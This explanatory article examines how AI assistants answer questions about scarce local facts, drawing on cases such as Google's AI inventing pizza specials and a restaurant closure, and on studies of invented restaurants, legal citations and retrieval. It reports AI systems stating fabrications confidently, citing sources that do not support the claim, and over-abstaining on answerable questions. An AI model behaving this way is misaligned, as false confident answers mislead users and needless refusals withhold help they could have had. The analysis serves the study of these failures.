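# Fabrication and hedging by AI assistants when local information is scarce

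## What do fabrication, hedging and calibration mean for a local question?

People ask AI assistants when the library shuts, how much notice a landlord must give, and who is standing for the school board. Here, "AI assistant" means a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, or the AI-written summary that a search engine such as Google shows above its links. Questions like these call for local information, meaning facts about one place, such as its businesses, rules, officials, candidates and events. Often very little of this information exists in writing, and an assistant can then invent an answer, repeat a poor source, stay vague, or tell the user that it does not know. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but they do very different amounts of harm.

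In August 2025 Stefanina's, a family pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, began getting calls about specials that it did not offer. Google's AI had listed at least two of them, according to PMQ, a pizzeria trade magazine that drew on a St. Louis television report. Vice described one as a large pizza for the price of a small one. Some customers got angry when the restaurant refused, and the family posted a warning on Facebook. *Whine and Dine*, Frank Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, quoted it: "We will not honor the Google AI specials." The article also wrongly placed the restaurant in Montana.

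An AI can name a source that doesn't visibly support its claim, as happened with Esin, a restaurant in Danville, California. A customer searched for its closing time that day, and Google's AI answered that the owner had announced Esin would close for good in March 2027. It also recommended the pot roast and the lemon meringue tart for a last meal. World Journal's *谷歌AI誤稱餐廳將永久歇業 店主出招馴服*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by the news site SFGATE, describes how the owner, Curtis deCarion, tried to trace the claim. When he asked the AI for its source, it cited a post on the review site Yelp, but he searched Yelp and found nothing that explained the claim. The correction took about two weeks.

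### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, and training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. What the model retains from this training, without looking anything up, is its parametric knowledge. The model has no entry for Stefanina's that it could check and find empty, and it usually has no record of which page a fact came from. Asked about the specials with no search tool, it produces words that its training makes probable for a pizzeria, such as "large pizza for the price of a small."

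The other route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching documents for a question and having the model answer from them. Products differ in the details, but the usual steps are these:

1. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, perhaps adding the user's location or the date.
2. A search engine matches the queries against its index, the stored record of pages it has visited, and returns a ranked list.
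3. The system cuts the pages into passages, scores each for relevance and keeps a limited number, since every extra page costs time and money.
4. The model receives the question together with those passages and writes the answer, often with links.

In step four, the model is still predicting words. The passages make some answers far more probable than others, but they do not stop the model from using its parametric knowledge. If the passages describe the pizzeria but leave out the price of lunch, the model can still supply a price. The sentence with that price will read like the ones around it, and it may link to a page where the price does not appear.

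An AI assistant's training data may contain only a handful of pages about a particular restaurant, compared with millions about pizza in general. Training also stops at some date, so the data cannot include last week's special.

A web search may find nothing useful. Perhaps nobody wrote the fact down, or it appears only where search engines have trouble reading it, such as in a photograph of a chalkboard, scanned council minutes or a post behind a login. A subject with few or no credible pages is called a data void, and any page that does exist on it carries great weight.

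Even when the page exists and the search engine has indexed it, the retrieved passages may leave it out. The system may keep a ten-year-old review and drop the menu, or fetch the menu of a pizzeria with a similar name in another state. Retrieved text counts as sufficient context if it contains enough to answer the question. Text can be closely related to the question and still be insufficient, such as a long article on Stefanina's history when the question is about today's specials.

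Each of the three needs a different repair when it fails. Better selection, for example, cannot help when nobody has written the relevant page. But scarcity does not explain every failure. The answer that announced Esin's closure also listed opening hours, which is roughly what the customer had asked for.

### Why local facts are scarce online

Local information is scarce mostly for ordinary reasons. Few people need to know when a particular library closes, so few write it down, and such facts go out of date quickly. In the United States, local newspapers used to record much of town life, but they are disappearing.

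Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, counts "news deserts" every year, counties without any source of professional, locally based news. Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) puts the number at 238, up from 150 in 2005 and up 26 in the past year. That implies 212 for 2025, though Medill first announced 213, the number in *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025) from PRSA, the trade body for public relations. The PRSA article also gives a 2025 count of 1,524 counties with a single remaining source. Those may be nearly as difficult for an assistant, since there is no second local source to contradict the outlet's mistakes. More than two newspapers closed for each one that launched, according to Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026), an Associated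 Press story.

Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) describes how closures left five counties along a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois with essentially no local journalism in a statewide election year. The regional paper has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Small owners already had thin margins when newsprint prices rose nearly 18% in a year and analysts expected newspaper revenue to fall about 5%. Someone who asks an assistant what a county board candidate said at a meeting there may be asking about a meeting that no reporter attended.

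The count is only a rough proxy for what an assistant can find. A county with no newspaper still has a government website and business listings, and people generally didn't rely on newspapers for pizza specials. The false specials appeared in Wentzville even though it is close enough to St. Louis for a television station to cover the story. News deserts probably matter most for questions about candidates, councils and courts, because reporters wrote most of the available information about them.

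### What an assistant can do with a question it cannot answer

In a made-up town, the library closes at 1 p.m. on Saturdays, but an old web directory still lists 4 p.m. A user asks an AI assistant for the Saturday closing time.

| Response | What the assistant writes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "It closes at 1 p.m." | The library's own page, or memory, or luck |
| Fabrication | "It closes at 5 p.m." | No source at all |
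| Repetition of a bad source | "It closes at 4 p.m." | The old directory |
| Vague answer | "Hours are usually shorter at weekends." | What is true of most libraries |
| Specific hedge | "An old directory gives 4 p.m. I found nothing newer, so call first." | The directory, with its weakness stated |
| Generic disclaimer | "It closes at 4 p.m. AI answers may contain mistakes." | The directory, plus a standing notice |
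| Abstention | "I could not find the Saturday hours." | A judgment that the evidence is insufficient |

Press accounts tend to call any of the false answers here a "hallucination." PMQ explains the word as a term for false information from AI systems, which covers both an invention and an accurate copy of a wrong page. Fabrication is narrower: a specific claim, stated as fact, that neither the world nor any source supports. Either kind of error can send someone to a locked library, but the difference matters to anyone trying to fix or check the system. A user who opens the link can often catch a fabrication, whereas a repeated error will match the linked page. An assistant that placed Stefanina's in Montana on the basis of Landymore's article could cite a real page for the claim.

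It can be impossible to tell from the outside which of the two has happened. Stefanina's nonexistent deal might have come from another pizzeria's coupon, an old page, or nowhere. A customer with a phone could not have established that the assistant fabricated it, though that is the natural reading.

The definition also misses lucky guesses. An assistant that makes up "1 p.m." is guessing just as it was when it made up "5 p.m.," but "1 p.m." happens to be right, so a grader will mark it correct. Any test that counts right answers gives credit for some guesses.

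A hedge is wording that shows the user which part of an answer is uncertain or unsupported. A generic disclaimer doesn't do this, because it appears under every answer and so can't help the user distinguish solid answers from invented ones. A vague answer doesn't do it either, and although it is hard to call false, it is useless to the user.

Abstention means declining to answer because the knowledge or evidence is insufficient. It is the right response when the library's Saturday hours can't be found. If the library's own page was among the passages and the assistant declined anyway, that is over-abstention, which means refusing a question the assistant could have answered from its own knowledge or its sources. Over-abstention avoids wrong answers but leaves the user without help that was available.

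### Calibration, and a hundred questions about one town

Calibration is agreement between the confidence expressed and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If an assistant claims to be 80% sure of each of fifty answers, forty of them should be right. In symbols, for every level of confidence *p*:

P(answer is right | stated confidence is *p*) = *p*

Researchers commonly measure calibration error by grouping a system's answers by stated confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. This is difficult with ordinary assistants because they rarely state their confidence as a number. Their wording conveys it instead, and a flat "It closes at 5 p.m." sounds close to certain.

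Suppose two assistants get the same 100 questions about a small town. Assistant A answers all of them, 40 correctly and 60 incorrectly. Assistant B answers 50, 38 correctly and 12 incorrectly, and declines the other 50.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 38 |
| Wrong | 60 | 12 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 40% | 38% |
| Accuracy when answering (right ÷ answered) | 40% | 76% |
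| Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 60 ÷ 60 = 100% | 12 ÷ 62 = 19% |

A ranking based on accuracy alone would put A first, two points ahead of B. But A gives a false answer three times in five, while B does so about one time in eight.

Suppose also that the two assistants run on the same underlying model and differ only in when they decline. Then by declining 50 questions, B lost the 2 correct answers that A gave on them (its over-abstention) and avoided A's 48 wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Score one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and minus *c* for a wrong one. A then scores 40 − 60*c* and B scores 38 − 12*c*, so B is the better assistant if *c* is above 1/24, meaning that a wrong answer does more than one twenty-fourth as much harm as a right one does good. It is hard to see how a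 wrong voter registration deadline, or a wrong notice period in an eviction, could do less harm than that.

The other two measures can also mislead. An assistant that declined all hundred questions would get 0% on the last line of the table, the best possible score. One that answered only one easy question, and got it right, would have 100% accuracy when answering. Neither assistant would be useful, so the figures have to be read together.

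None of the three scores reflects hedging, either. Suppose Assistant C gives the same hundred answers as A, but marks the 50 that B would have declined as near-guesses, with a 4% chance of being right, and gives the rest a 76% chance. C gets the same scores as A: 40%, 40% and 100%. But C is perfectly calibrated, because 2 of the 50 near-guesses are right and 38 of the other 50. If A's tone conveys 95% confidence throughout, A overstates its accuracy by 55 points.

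An assistant can also be calibrated without being informative. A could label each of its hundred answers "40% sure" and be perfectly calibrated, but the user still wouldn't know which 40 to believe. C is more useful because its confidence is higher for the answers that are more often right.

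## Do models invent more about places with a thin online record?

Models appear to invent more about places with a thin online record, at least in large American cities. The main evidence concerns restaurants. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for recommendations in 304 neighborhoods and checked the names against a database of real venues. On average, 31.1% of the names had no match. The share was higher in neighborhoods where fewer people ate out and where restaurants had fewer Yelp reviews. The prompt gave the models no way to decline, so it's unclear from the audit whether they would have admitted to guessing.

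### Ten names and nothing else

The neighborhoods are in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. For each one, Chen and colleagues wrote 320 versions of the same request, covering every combination of five income brackets, eight age groups, two sexes and four kinds of diner, from local resident to tourist. A typical prompt asked for ten restaurants within 5 km of the neighborhood's center for a woman in her thirties who lives there and has a household income between $50,000 and $100,000. It told the model to return only names. The researchers sent these prompts to two models from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-6 Luna), two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and one from Meta (Llama 3.3 70B). They also ran a second version of the experiment with a list of real restaurants in the prompt, which brought the total to almost a million queries.

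The researchers then compared each name with the food venues within 5 km in a database that combines 2024 listings from SafeGraph and Foursquare. If no venue had a matching name, allowing for small differences in spelling, the answer counted toward what the paper calls the hallucination rate.

The rate counts each distinct name once, however often the model recommends it. If a model recommends one real pizzeria 300 times and one imaginary pizzeria once, its rate is 50%, although hardly any user would see the imaginary one. The chance that a given recommendation is false is a different figure, and could be much lower than 31.1%.

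Chen and colleagues found at least 100 real venues around every neighborhood, so a model asked for ten could always give ten correct answers. In a town with six restaurants, any model that followed the same prompt would make at least four errors. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to smaller cities, where restaurants are sparser and have less of an online presence.

### Which neighborhoods get the invented names

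Chen and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the rate of invented names varies with each neighborhood characteristic while holding the others fixed. The regression covered the 286 neighborhoods with complete data and accounted for differences between the five cities and between the five models.

| Neighborhood characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Visits to food venues within 5 km | −0.098 |
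| Share of residents with a bachelor's degree | −0.053 |
| Yelp reviews of a typical restaurant nearby | −0.029 |
| Population density | −0.013 |
| Mix of household incomes | −0.001 (not significant) |
| Share of workers who walk to work | +0.018 |
| Median household income | +0.044 |

Each coefficient gives the change for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much neighborhoods typically differ. The coefficients appear to be in the same units as the rate. If so, one standard deviation more visits goes with a rate nearly 10 percentage points lower, and one standard deviation more Yelp reviews with a rate about 3 points lower.

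A thin record does go with more invention, but the online part of the record matters less than foot traffic. Chen and colleagues treat visits and reviews as two parts of one "public information footprint," which is reasonable, since people write about the places they go to. Some of the pattern could also be luck, because areas with many visits tend to have many restaurants, and a made-up name is more likely to match a real one in Manhattan than on the edge of Houston. The models may guess just as often in Manhattan but be right by chance more often. The regression doesn't control for the number of venues, although a companion regression on which restaurants the models overlook does.

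Other things equal, richer neighborhoods had a higher rate of restaurant names that didn't match the database, contrary to the expectation that models do worse in poor neighborhoods. The paper's suggested explanation is that affluent, walkable areas may have more small, niche restaurants that residents know well but few people write about. If so, some of the unmatched names there could be real places that are also missing from the database. The result doesn't mean that models invent more restaurants in rich neighborhoods than in poor ones, because rich neighborhoods usually have more graduates, and more education was associated with a lower rate.

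### Is an unmatched name an invention?

A restaurant that isn't in the database is not always invented. It may have opened after 2024, or neither listing may have included it. It may also be real but on the other side of the city, which is a bad answer for someone who asked about one neighborhood, but a different mistake from making up a restaurant. Matches can also be misleading, because a restaurant that closed last year still counts as a match, and so does a guess that happens to be a real name.

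To test for this, Chen and colleagues added Yelp listings collected in April 2026 and recalculated the rate for each neighborhood. The new rates had a correlation of 0.986 with the old ones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is good evidence about which neighborhoods have the worst rates, but weaker evidence for the 31.1% itself, because a correlation doesn't measure the overall level. If every neighborhood's rate had dropped by ten points, the correlation would still have been 1. Extra listings can only turn unmatched names into matched ones, so 31.1% is best read as the top of a range.

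### Newer models, web search and a list of real restaurants

The rate was lower for newer models, falling from 35.2% for GPT-4o-mini to 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Together with the average, these figures imply a rate of about 41% for Llama. It is less clear whether the gap between thinly and well documented neighborhoods has closed, because the regression pools all five models.

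Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Luna with live web search, which should help if the problem is missing knowledge. The fabrication rate fell significantly in only two of the five cities. Neighborhoods with high rates without search mostly still had high rates with it (the correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.88). In three cities, search increased the share of real restaurants that the model never named.

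This is disappointing for search, but the database may have hidden part of the benefit. A web search can find restaurants that opened in 2025, which a 2024 listing cannot contain. If search replaced some invented names with those of new restaurants, the audit would still have counted the new names as hallucinations.

In the other version of the experiment, each prompt listed 100 real restaurants with their addresses, and the model was instructed to pick ten and add no others. The hallucination rate fell to 0.0%. This shows that the models can stick to a list they are given, but the task is closer to copying than to recalling, and it assumes that somebody has already compiled the list. A list of Wentzville's restaurants would not have stopped Google's AI from inventing specials at Stefanina's unless it also included the specials.

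Even when choosing from the supplied list, the average model never picked 41.5% of the restaurants in 320 requests for ten picks each. All five models ignored 18.8% of the restaurants, compared with the 2.0% expected if each model had skipped restaurants independently. The number of Yelp reviews predicted whether a model would pick a restaurant far better than its Yelp rating did, with a coefficient about 14 times as large. A restaurant with a thin online record therefore loses customers even when the models invent nothing, and users are unlikely to notice because every name in the answer is real.

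### The same legal problem in three cities

Claims about laws are easier to check than claims about restaurants, because the text is public and a lawyer can look up the section a model cites. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems from a Reddit legal advice forum, 25 each on housing, employment and family, and 25 on crime and traffic. They removed clues to where each problem had happened, then gave it to three models as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, in London and in Sydney. They asked for an answer, the provision that supports it and a summary of that provision. Two of the authors, both lawyers, compared the summaries with the actual text.

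The models were the late-2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All have had several successors, so the error rates are out of date, and the differences between places are more interesting.

| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Major error | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| "No Law" replies, out of 300 | 26 | 31 | 29 |
| Any error, leaving out "No Law" replies | 50% | 61% | 68% |

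Major errors are the better guide to invention, because minor errors can be harmless. In one Los Angeles case, the model correctly told a tenant that the landlord had 21 days to return a deposit, but it cited subsection (g)(1) of the California code instead of (h)(1). That mistake counts toward the 45%. The rate of major errors is nearly twice as high in Sydney as in Los Angeles.

The models made up a whole law in only 0.5% of answers. They also invented sections of real laws or gave false summaries of real sections. In a Sydney case about a defendant who flees before trial, the model cited a real section of a New South Wales act and summarized it as a power to issue an arrest warrant. In fact, the section lets an offender who lost parole because of false information ask the Supreme Court for a direction. A reader who checked only that the act exists would miss this fabrication.

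The sharpest contrast is between two laws cited in the Sydney answers. Of the 33 answers that cited the Fair Work Act, the federal law that covers employment across Australia, 13 (39.4%) contained an error. All 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales, contained an error. Curran and colleagues suggest that models see the federal law more often in training because people write more about laws that govern more people.

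Tenancy law may be harder than employment law, but difficulty alone does not explain why the gap between them was much wider in Sydney. Housing had the highest error rate in all three cities, exceeding the rate for employment by 12 points in Los Angeles, 13 in London and 37 in Sydney. In Los Angeles the models mostly cited California codes for both subjects, whereas in Sydney employment falls under a federal act and housing under a state one. Crime and family law follow the same pattern. Their error rates were nearly equal in Los Angeles and London, but in Sydney the rate was 68% for crime and traffic, which are mostly state matters, and 56% for family law, which is mostly federal. Each of these rates is based on only 75 answers, and the three models answered the same questions.

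The tenancy act is available online, where Curran and colleagues looked up the sections. But there is probably less material about it, such as law firm pages, advice columns and forum posts. A model working from memory depends on that material far more than a person who can read the act does.

### Did the models become more cautious in Sydney?

The prompt invited the models to say that no written law applied, and the researchers labeled such replies "No Law." The number of these replies barely changed, from 26 in Los Angeles to 31 in London and 29 in Sydney. One might expect it to have increased along with the errors if the models were more cautious where they knew less.

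But "No Law" is an imperfect sign of caution. A model that replies that no written law limits a landlord's power to keep a deposit is making a claim about the legal system, which can be false, rather than admitting ignorance. The error rates never count these replies as errors, so a model could lower its rate by wrongly claiming that no law exists. Gemini gave 75 of the 86 "No Law" replies. Its error rate in Sydney was 63%, slightly lower than Claude's 65%, but it was 83% among the answers that cited a law. Claude gave only one "No Law" reply in 300 answers, so leaving those replies out hardly changes its figures.

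The method also removed real refusals. In eight cases, Gemini most often gave no answer, and the researchers scored its next most frequent response instead. That makes sense in a study of legal errors, but it means the results can't show whether models abstain more about places they have less information on.

Disagreement among repeated responses was a better sign of uncertainty. Curran and colleagues put each question to each model ten times and scored the most common response. The ten responses ranged from all identical to all different. The more they agreed, the less often the most common one was wrong. The rank correlation between agreement and error rate was −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major ones, where −1 means that one quantity always falls as the other rises.

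These correlations make the method look slightly better than it is. They use the average error rate at each level of agreement, from one matching response to ten, so they don't mean that agreement predicts almost perfectly whether a single answer is wrong. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.60, and not statistically significant by the usual standard. Responses also had to match word for word, so a harmless change of phrasing counted as disagreement.

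Even so, the result matters for calibration. A user who asks once gets one answer in a confident tone, but the same model might have given a different section number in the same tone if asked again. How much the answers vary helps indicate how likely any one of them is to be right, and a user can't tell that from the wording of a single answer.

### From the federal government to city hall

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, found a similar pattern. It gave ten models that could search the web 4,097 multiple-choice questions on topics such as eligibility, fees and deadlines, written from government web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia. Average accuracy was 65.6% for federal questions, 62.6% for state or provincial ones and 56.7% for local ones. Five volunteers with a search engine and no time limit averaged about 93% on a sample of 150 questions.

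The models also searched more when the question was local. GPT-5.4 searched for 40.4% of federal questions and 93.3% of local ones, and its accuracy was 1.9 points higher on the local questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for nearly everything but scored 22.5 points lower on local questions than on federal ones. Gemini 3 Flash searched for only 28.4% of local questions, up from 5.0% of federal ones.

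That increase in lookups is some of the best evidence that models behave differently when they know less. Looking things up more often is the right response, although the models could have been reacting to cues in the question, such as the name of a city or a request for a fee. The models could not decline to answer. Each question had eight options, at least one of them correct, and a model had to select exactly the right set. A wrong choice was an error but not quite an invention, because Liu and colleagues had supplied the false options.

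The information was also available on the web, since every question came from a page on an official site. When the researchers reran the failed questions with that page in the prompt, the models got only 2.3% to 4.8% of them wrong. The restaurant audit had much the same result with its supplied list. Across the ten models, about 72% of the failures happened because the model had not searched or had not found the right page.

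### Cairo, Kabul and Sucre

The pattern is less clear outside rich countries. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from two map databases, OpenStreetMap and Foursquare, with 2,100 multiple-choice questions for each city. One question asks whether "Silver Spoon Cafe," "Haidian Library" or neither is a place in Beijing. The researchers made up the cafe with the help of another model. Other questions ask which places are near each other, or how long a road is.

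Wang and colleagues first tested models on Beijing, London and New York, and then on Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, Bolivia, which have less online coverage. They conclude that models hallucinate more for the less represented cities, but averaging the overall scores of the seven models they report for all six cities gives a different impression.

| City | Average score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 46% | 34% |
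| Sucre | 42% | 35% |
| Beijing | 42% | 36% |
| Kabul | 41% | 34% |
| Cairo | 40% | 37% |
| London | 40% | 37% |

New York stands out with the highest score, and the other five cities are close together. London, probably one of the most written-about cities in the world, comes last by a small margin. The models do not much better than random guessing for any city, which leaves little room for differences to appear.

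The claim holds for one kind of question, about relations between places, such as which landmarks are close together. The three less represented cities have the lowest averages on these questions, at 34% to 35%, against 37% to 41% for the others. But on telling real places from invented ones, the task closest to the restaurant audit, the models did better for Kabul (47%) than for Beijing (41%) or London (42%).

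One possible reason is that the benchmark includes only places that somebody has put on a map. In a city where volunteers have mapped even the corner shops, a randomly chosen place is likely to be obscure. In a thinly mapped city, it is more likely to be a university or a large hotel. The questions about Kabul may therefore have been easier because less of the city is mapped.

The researchers also tried a version with an extra option, "Cannot Determine." Many models used it, but at very different rates, and those that used it least tended to rise in the ranking. Ranking by accuracy alone favors models that guess, as with the two assistants in the hundred questions about one town.

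*NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of factual questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, found a starker gap. In English, models scored about 50% on each of the two Western countries and about 30 points lower on Nigeria. The paper argues that a thin online record does not explain such gaps, because models scored about the same on the United States (50.2%) and the United Kingdom (49.2%), even though the United States has a far larger online presence.

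This conclusion seems premature, because the web has an enormous amount about both countries. A hundred more pages about a fact that already has ten thousand will hardly help a model learn it, while going from two pages to a hundred may help a great deal. Comparing two well-documented countries therefore can't rule out a steep drop in accuracy for places with very few pages. The comparison does show that page counts are a crude predictor of accuracy, as the figures for London and Sucre also suggest.

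Gaps exist inside rich countries as well. In *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark about France, models answered questions about the capital region and national matters more accurately than questions about other regions. The order of the regions by accuracy was about the same in three model families, which suggests a shared cause, most likely their training text.

### Rural counties, with permission to say "I don't know"

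None of these tests samples small towns specifically, but *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) comes closest, with 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. Some questions came from local news and local Reddit forums. Others came from census and similar data on 180 counties, split evenly between urban, suburban and rural, and about half of these asked for a number, such as a county's median household income. The prompts allowed models to express uncertainty, and the researchers recorded how often each model gave a real answer.

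On the numerical questions, GPT-4o answered 39.8% and its successor GPT-4.1 answered 100%, but both had an accuracy of only 6.2%. GPT-4o gave 34 to 37 wrong answers per hundred questions, depending on whether accuracy counts all questions or only the ones a model answered, while GPT-4.1 gave 94. Most of the other models resembled GPT-4.1. Answers had to be within 2% of the true figure, so some of the incomes marked wrong may have been useful approximations. But a model can decline to give a county's median income when it lacks the information, as GPT-4o often did.

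Search had mixed effects on accuracy. With it, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 15.5% on numerical questions but fell from 47.0% to 35.6% on non-numerical ones, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5% to 56.8%. The paper's headline gain of 13.6 points for Gemini matches a comparison with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models answered every non-numerical question without search but declined some with it, when GPT-4.1 answered 92.9% and Gemini 91.7%.

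These models date from 2024 and 2025. The averages combine all kinds of county, so they show how readily the models guessed about local facts but not whether they guessed more about rural counties than urban ones. Gao and colleagues also drew their 180 counties from the 681 with complete data, out of more than 3,000 in the country, and they acknowledge that rural counties with little online presence remain underrepresented.

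Researchers can only grade answers against facts that somebody has already written down, in a business listing, on a map or on a government page. Any test with an answer key therefore excludes questions about unreported events, such as the candidates' meetings in southern Illinois.

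## What do models do when the retrieved pages lack the answer?

When there is no answer key, researchers can create the scarcity themselves. They take a question whose answer they know and change only the passages the model receives, so any change in the answers comes from the passages. The questions are about presidents, drugs and visa rules rather than small towns, but the model is in much the same position, with a question and some text that doesn't settle it.

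Models respond differently depending on how the retrieved pages fall short. Evidence is missing if nothing in the pages gives the answer or narrows it down. It is partial if the pages narrow the answer down or cover only part of the question. It is misleading if the pages support a definite answer that is wrong. Even small models can abstain reliably when evidence is missing and the prompt tells them to. They do worse with partial evidence, and they often repeat the wrong answer from a misleading page.

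### What counts as enough text

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, turned the idea of "enough text" into a definition that a person or a program can apply. For a question *Q* and retrieved text *C*:

(*Q*, *C*) has sufficient context if and only if there is some answer *A′* that is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*

A "plausible" answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, whether or not it is true. That makes the definition usable in a live product, where nobody has the right answer to compare with. It also means that a page with the wrong closing time counts as sufficient context for a question about closing times.

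Text can be sufficient even if the reader must combine up to four linked facts to reach the answer, as long as every link is in the text. Text is insufficient if it contradicts itself or leaves the question ambiguous. For example, "Bob lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Bob lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Another sentence about his train from Paris to Marseille would show that he lives in France.

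Joren and colleagues labeled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand, according to whether the text was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched 93% of their labels. They then used it to label about 1,450 questions from three public test sets: FreshQA, whose questions are about facts that change over time, and HotpotQA and Musique, where many questions require combining several facts. The model labeled the text insufficient for 22.6% of the FreshQA questions and 55.4% of the Musique ones.

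### The rise from 10.2% to 66.1%

The best-known result from this work is that wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no retrieved text to 66.1% with insufficient text. Both figures come from a single model, Gemma, according to *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a blog post by two of the study's authors. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) repeats the figures without naming a model, which makes them seem to apply to models in general. The version tested was Gemma 2 27B, which Google released in June 2024. It gave far more wrong answers than the other models on two of the three test sets.

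The two percentages also cover different questions, since the 10.2% is for a whole test set and the 66.1% is only for the questions with insufficient text, which may be harder. Rashtchian and Juan don't name the test set, but it is probably Musique, where 183 wrong answers to the 277 questions with insufficient text would give 66.1%. No whole number of wrong answers to FreshQA's 102 such questions gives that figure. On HotpotQA, Gemma got 37.9% of such questions right, so it could have got at most 62.1% wrong.

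If the dataset was Musique, the difference in questions can't explain much of the 56-point increase. When given no text, Gemma answered 51 of the 500 questions incorrectly. Even if all 51 were among the 277, its error rate on them would have been 18.4%. So at least 47 of the 56 points must come from adding the text or from the accompanying change of prompt.

Other models did better, and so did Gemma on other questions. Joren and colleagues tested five models on the 52 hand-labeled pairs with insufficient text. The models abstained on 50% to 73% of these pairs and gave wrong answers to between 15.4% (GPT-4o) and 40.4% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Gemma answered 34.6% incorrectly, about half its widely cited error rate. All of these models are now more than two years old.

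The researchers also found that models abstained less once they had text to read. The largest drop was for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 100% to 18.6% on FreshQA. The retrieved pages contained the answer to more than three-quarters of those questions, so retrieval should have reduced abstention a lot.

Models sometimes answered correctly even when the retrieved text was insufficient, because some questions had only two possible answers and the model had already memorized the answers to others. Neither guessing nor memory helps much with a question like what a pizzeria charges for lunch.

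### Why some text can be worse than none

Most of the text Gemma was given was relevant, like the article on Stefanina's history that leaves out today's specials, so the common retelling of its result as "irrelevant text is worse than none" is inaccurate. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that extra text makes a model more confident, so that it answers where it would otherwise have abstained. This fits with how a model writes. Without any text, it has little information about an obscure person, and "I don't know" is a fairly probable reply. Musique supplies 20 passages on related subjects, full of names, dates and places. Some of these are the type of answer the question asks for, and each mention of a name makes it more probable as the next word. Joren and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but later experiments that varied the text more carefully give it some support.

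### Missing and misleading passages

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested small models on the same questions with four qualities of evidence. The benchmark, GRAB-RAG, has 500 questions from Natural Questions, most of which need a single fact, and 500 from HotpotQA. The model always receives five passages:

- **Supportive:** all five come from pages that contain the answer, with repeats where there are too few.
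- **Degraded:** three contain the answer. The other two are near misses, which the search ranked highly although they lack it.
- **Missing:** all five are near misses.
- **Misleading:** one is an answer passage with the answer changed, and four are near misses.

A program made the changes by swapping the answer for something of the same type. In a passage about Ram Nath Kovind taking office as president of India in July 2017, it replaced his name with Jaime Jarrín. In another, it changed the date of Mount Etna's last eruption from 2017 to 1997. The program produced a clean swap for 532 of the 1,000 questions, and Setiawan compared missing and misleading evidence on those questions.

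The models were Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and can run on a home computer. Each reply had to include a decision to answer or abstain. The table shows the share of questions the models answered when told to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information.

| Model | Questions from | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading |
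|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Natural Questions | 1.0% | 43.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | HotpotQA | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 0.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.9% | 27.9% |

Setiawan's introduction puts the maximum for missing evidence at 3%, but no figure in the full results is above 1%. The average for misleading evidence is 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were right.

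Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, even a correct one. This standard is harsh, because the prompt told the model to use only the passages, and just one of the five contained an answer. A model that repeats "Jaime Jarrín" has followed the prompt. It has repeated a bad source, which is a different error from fabrication, and it had sufficient context by Joren and colleagues' definition. Setiawan similarly explains that the instruction makes the model check whether the passages contain enough information, which they do, but the information is false.

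The models did much better on HotpotQA, possibly because its questions depend on a chain of facts, and a swapped name tends to break the chain in a way the model can detect. A question about library hours doesn't depend on a chain, so in that respect it is closer to Natural Questions, where Qwen and Llama answered more than 70% of the time.

With supportive passages, the instruction also cut the share of questions the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the answers it eliminated had been right. Asking the models to reason about sufficiency before deciding lowered the figure for misleading passages only slightly, from 41.6% to 37.8%, and made them decline more questions they could have answered.

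Comparing answers with the model's memory had a much larger effect. Each model answered once with the passages and once without them, and a program replaced the answer with an abstention if the two conflicted. Models then answered only 13.3% of the misleading questions. But the program also discarded the answers to half of the questions that the models could answer correctly from good passages.

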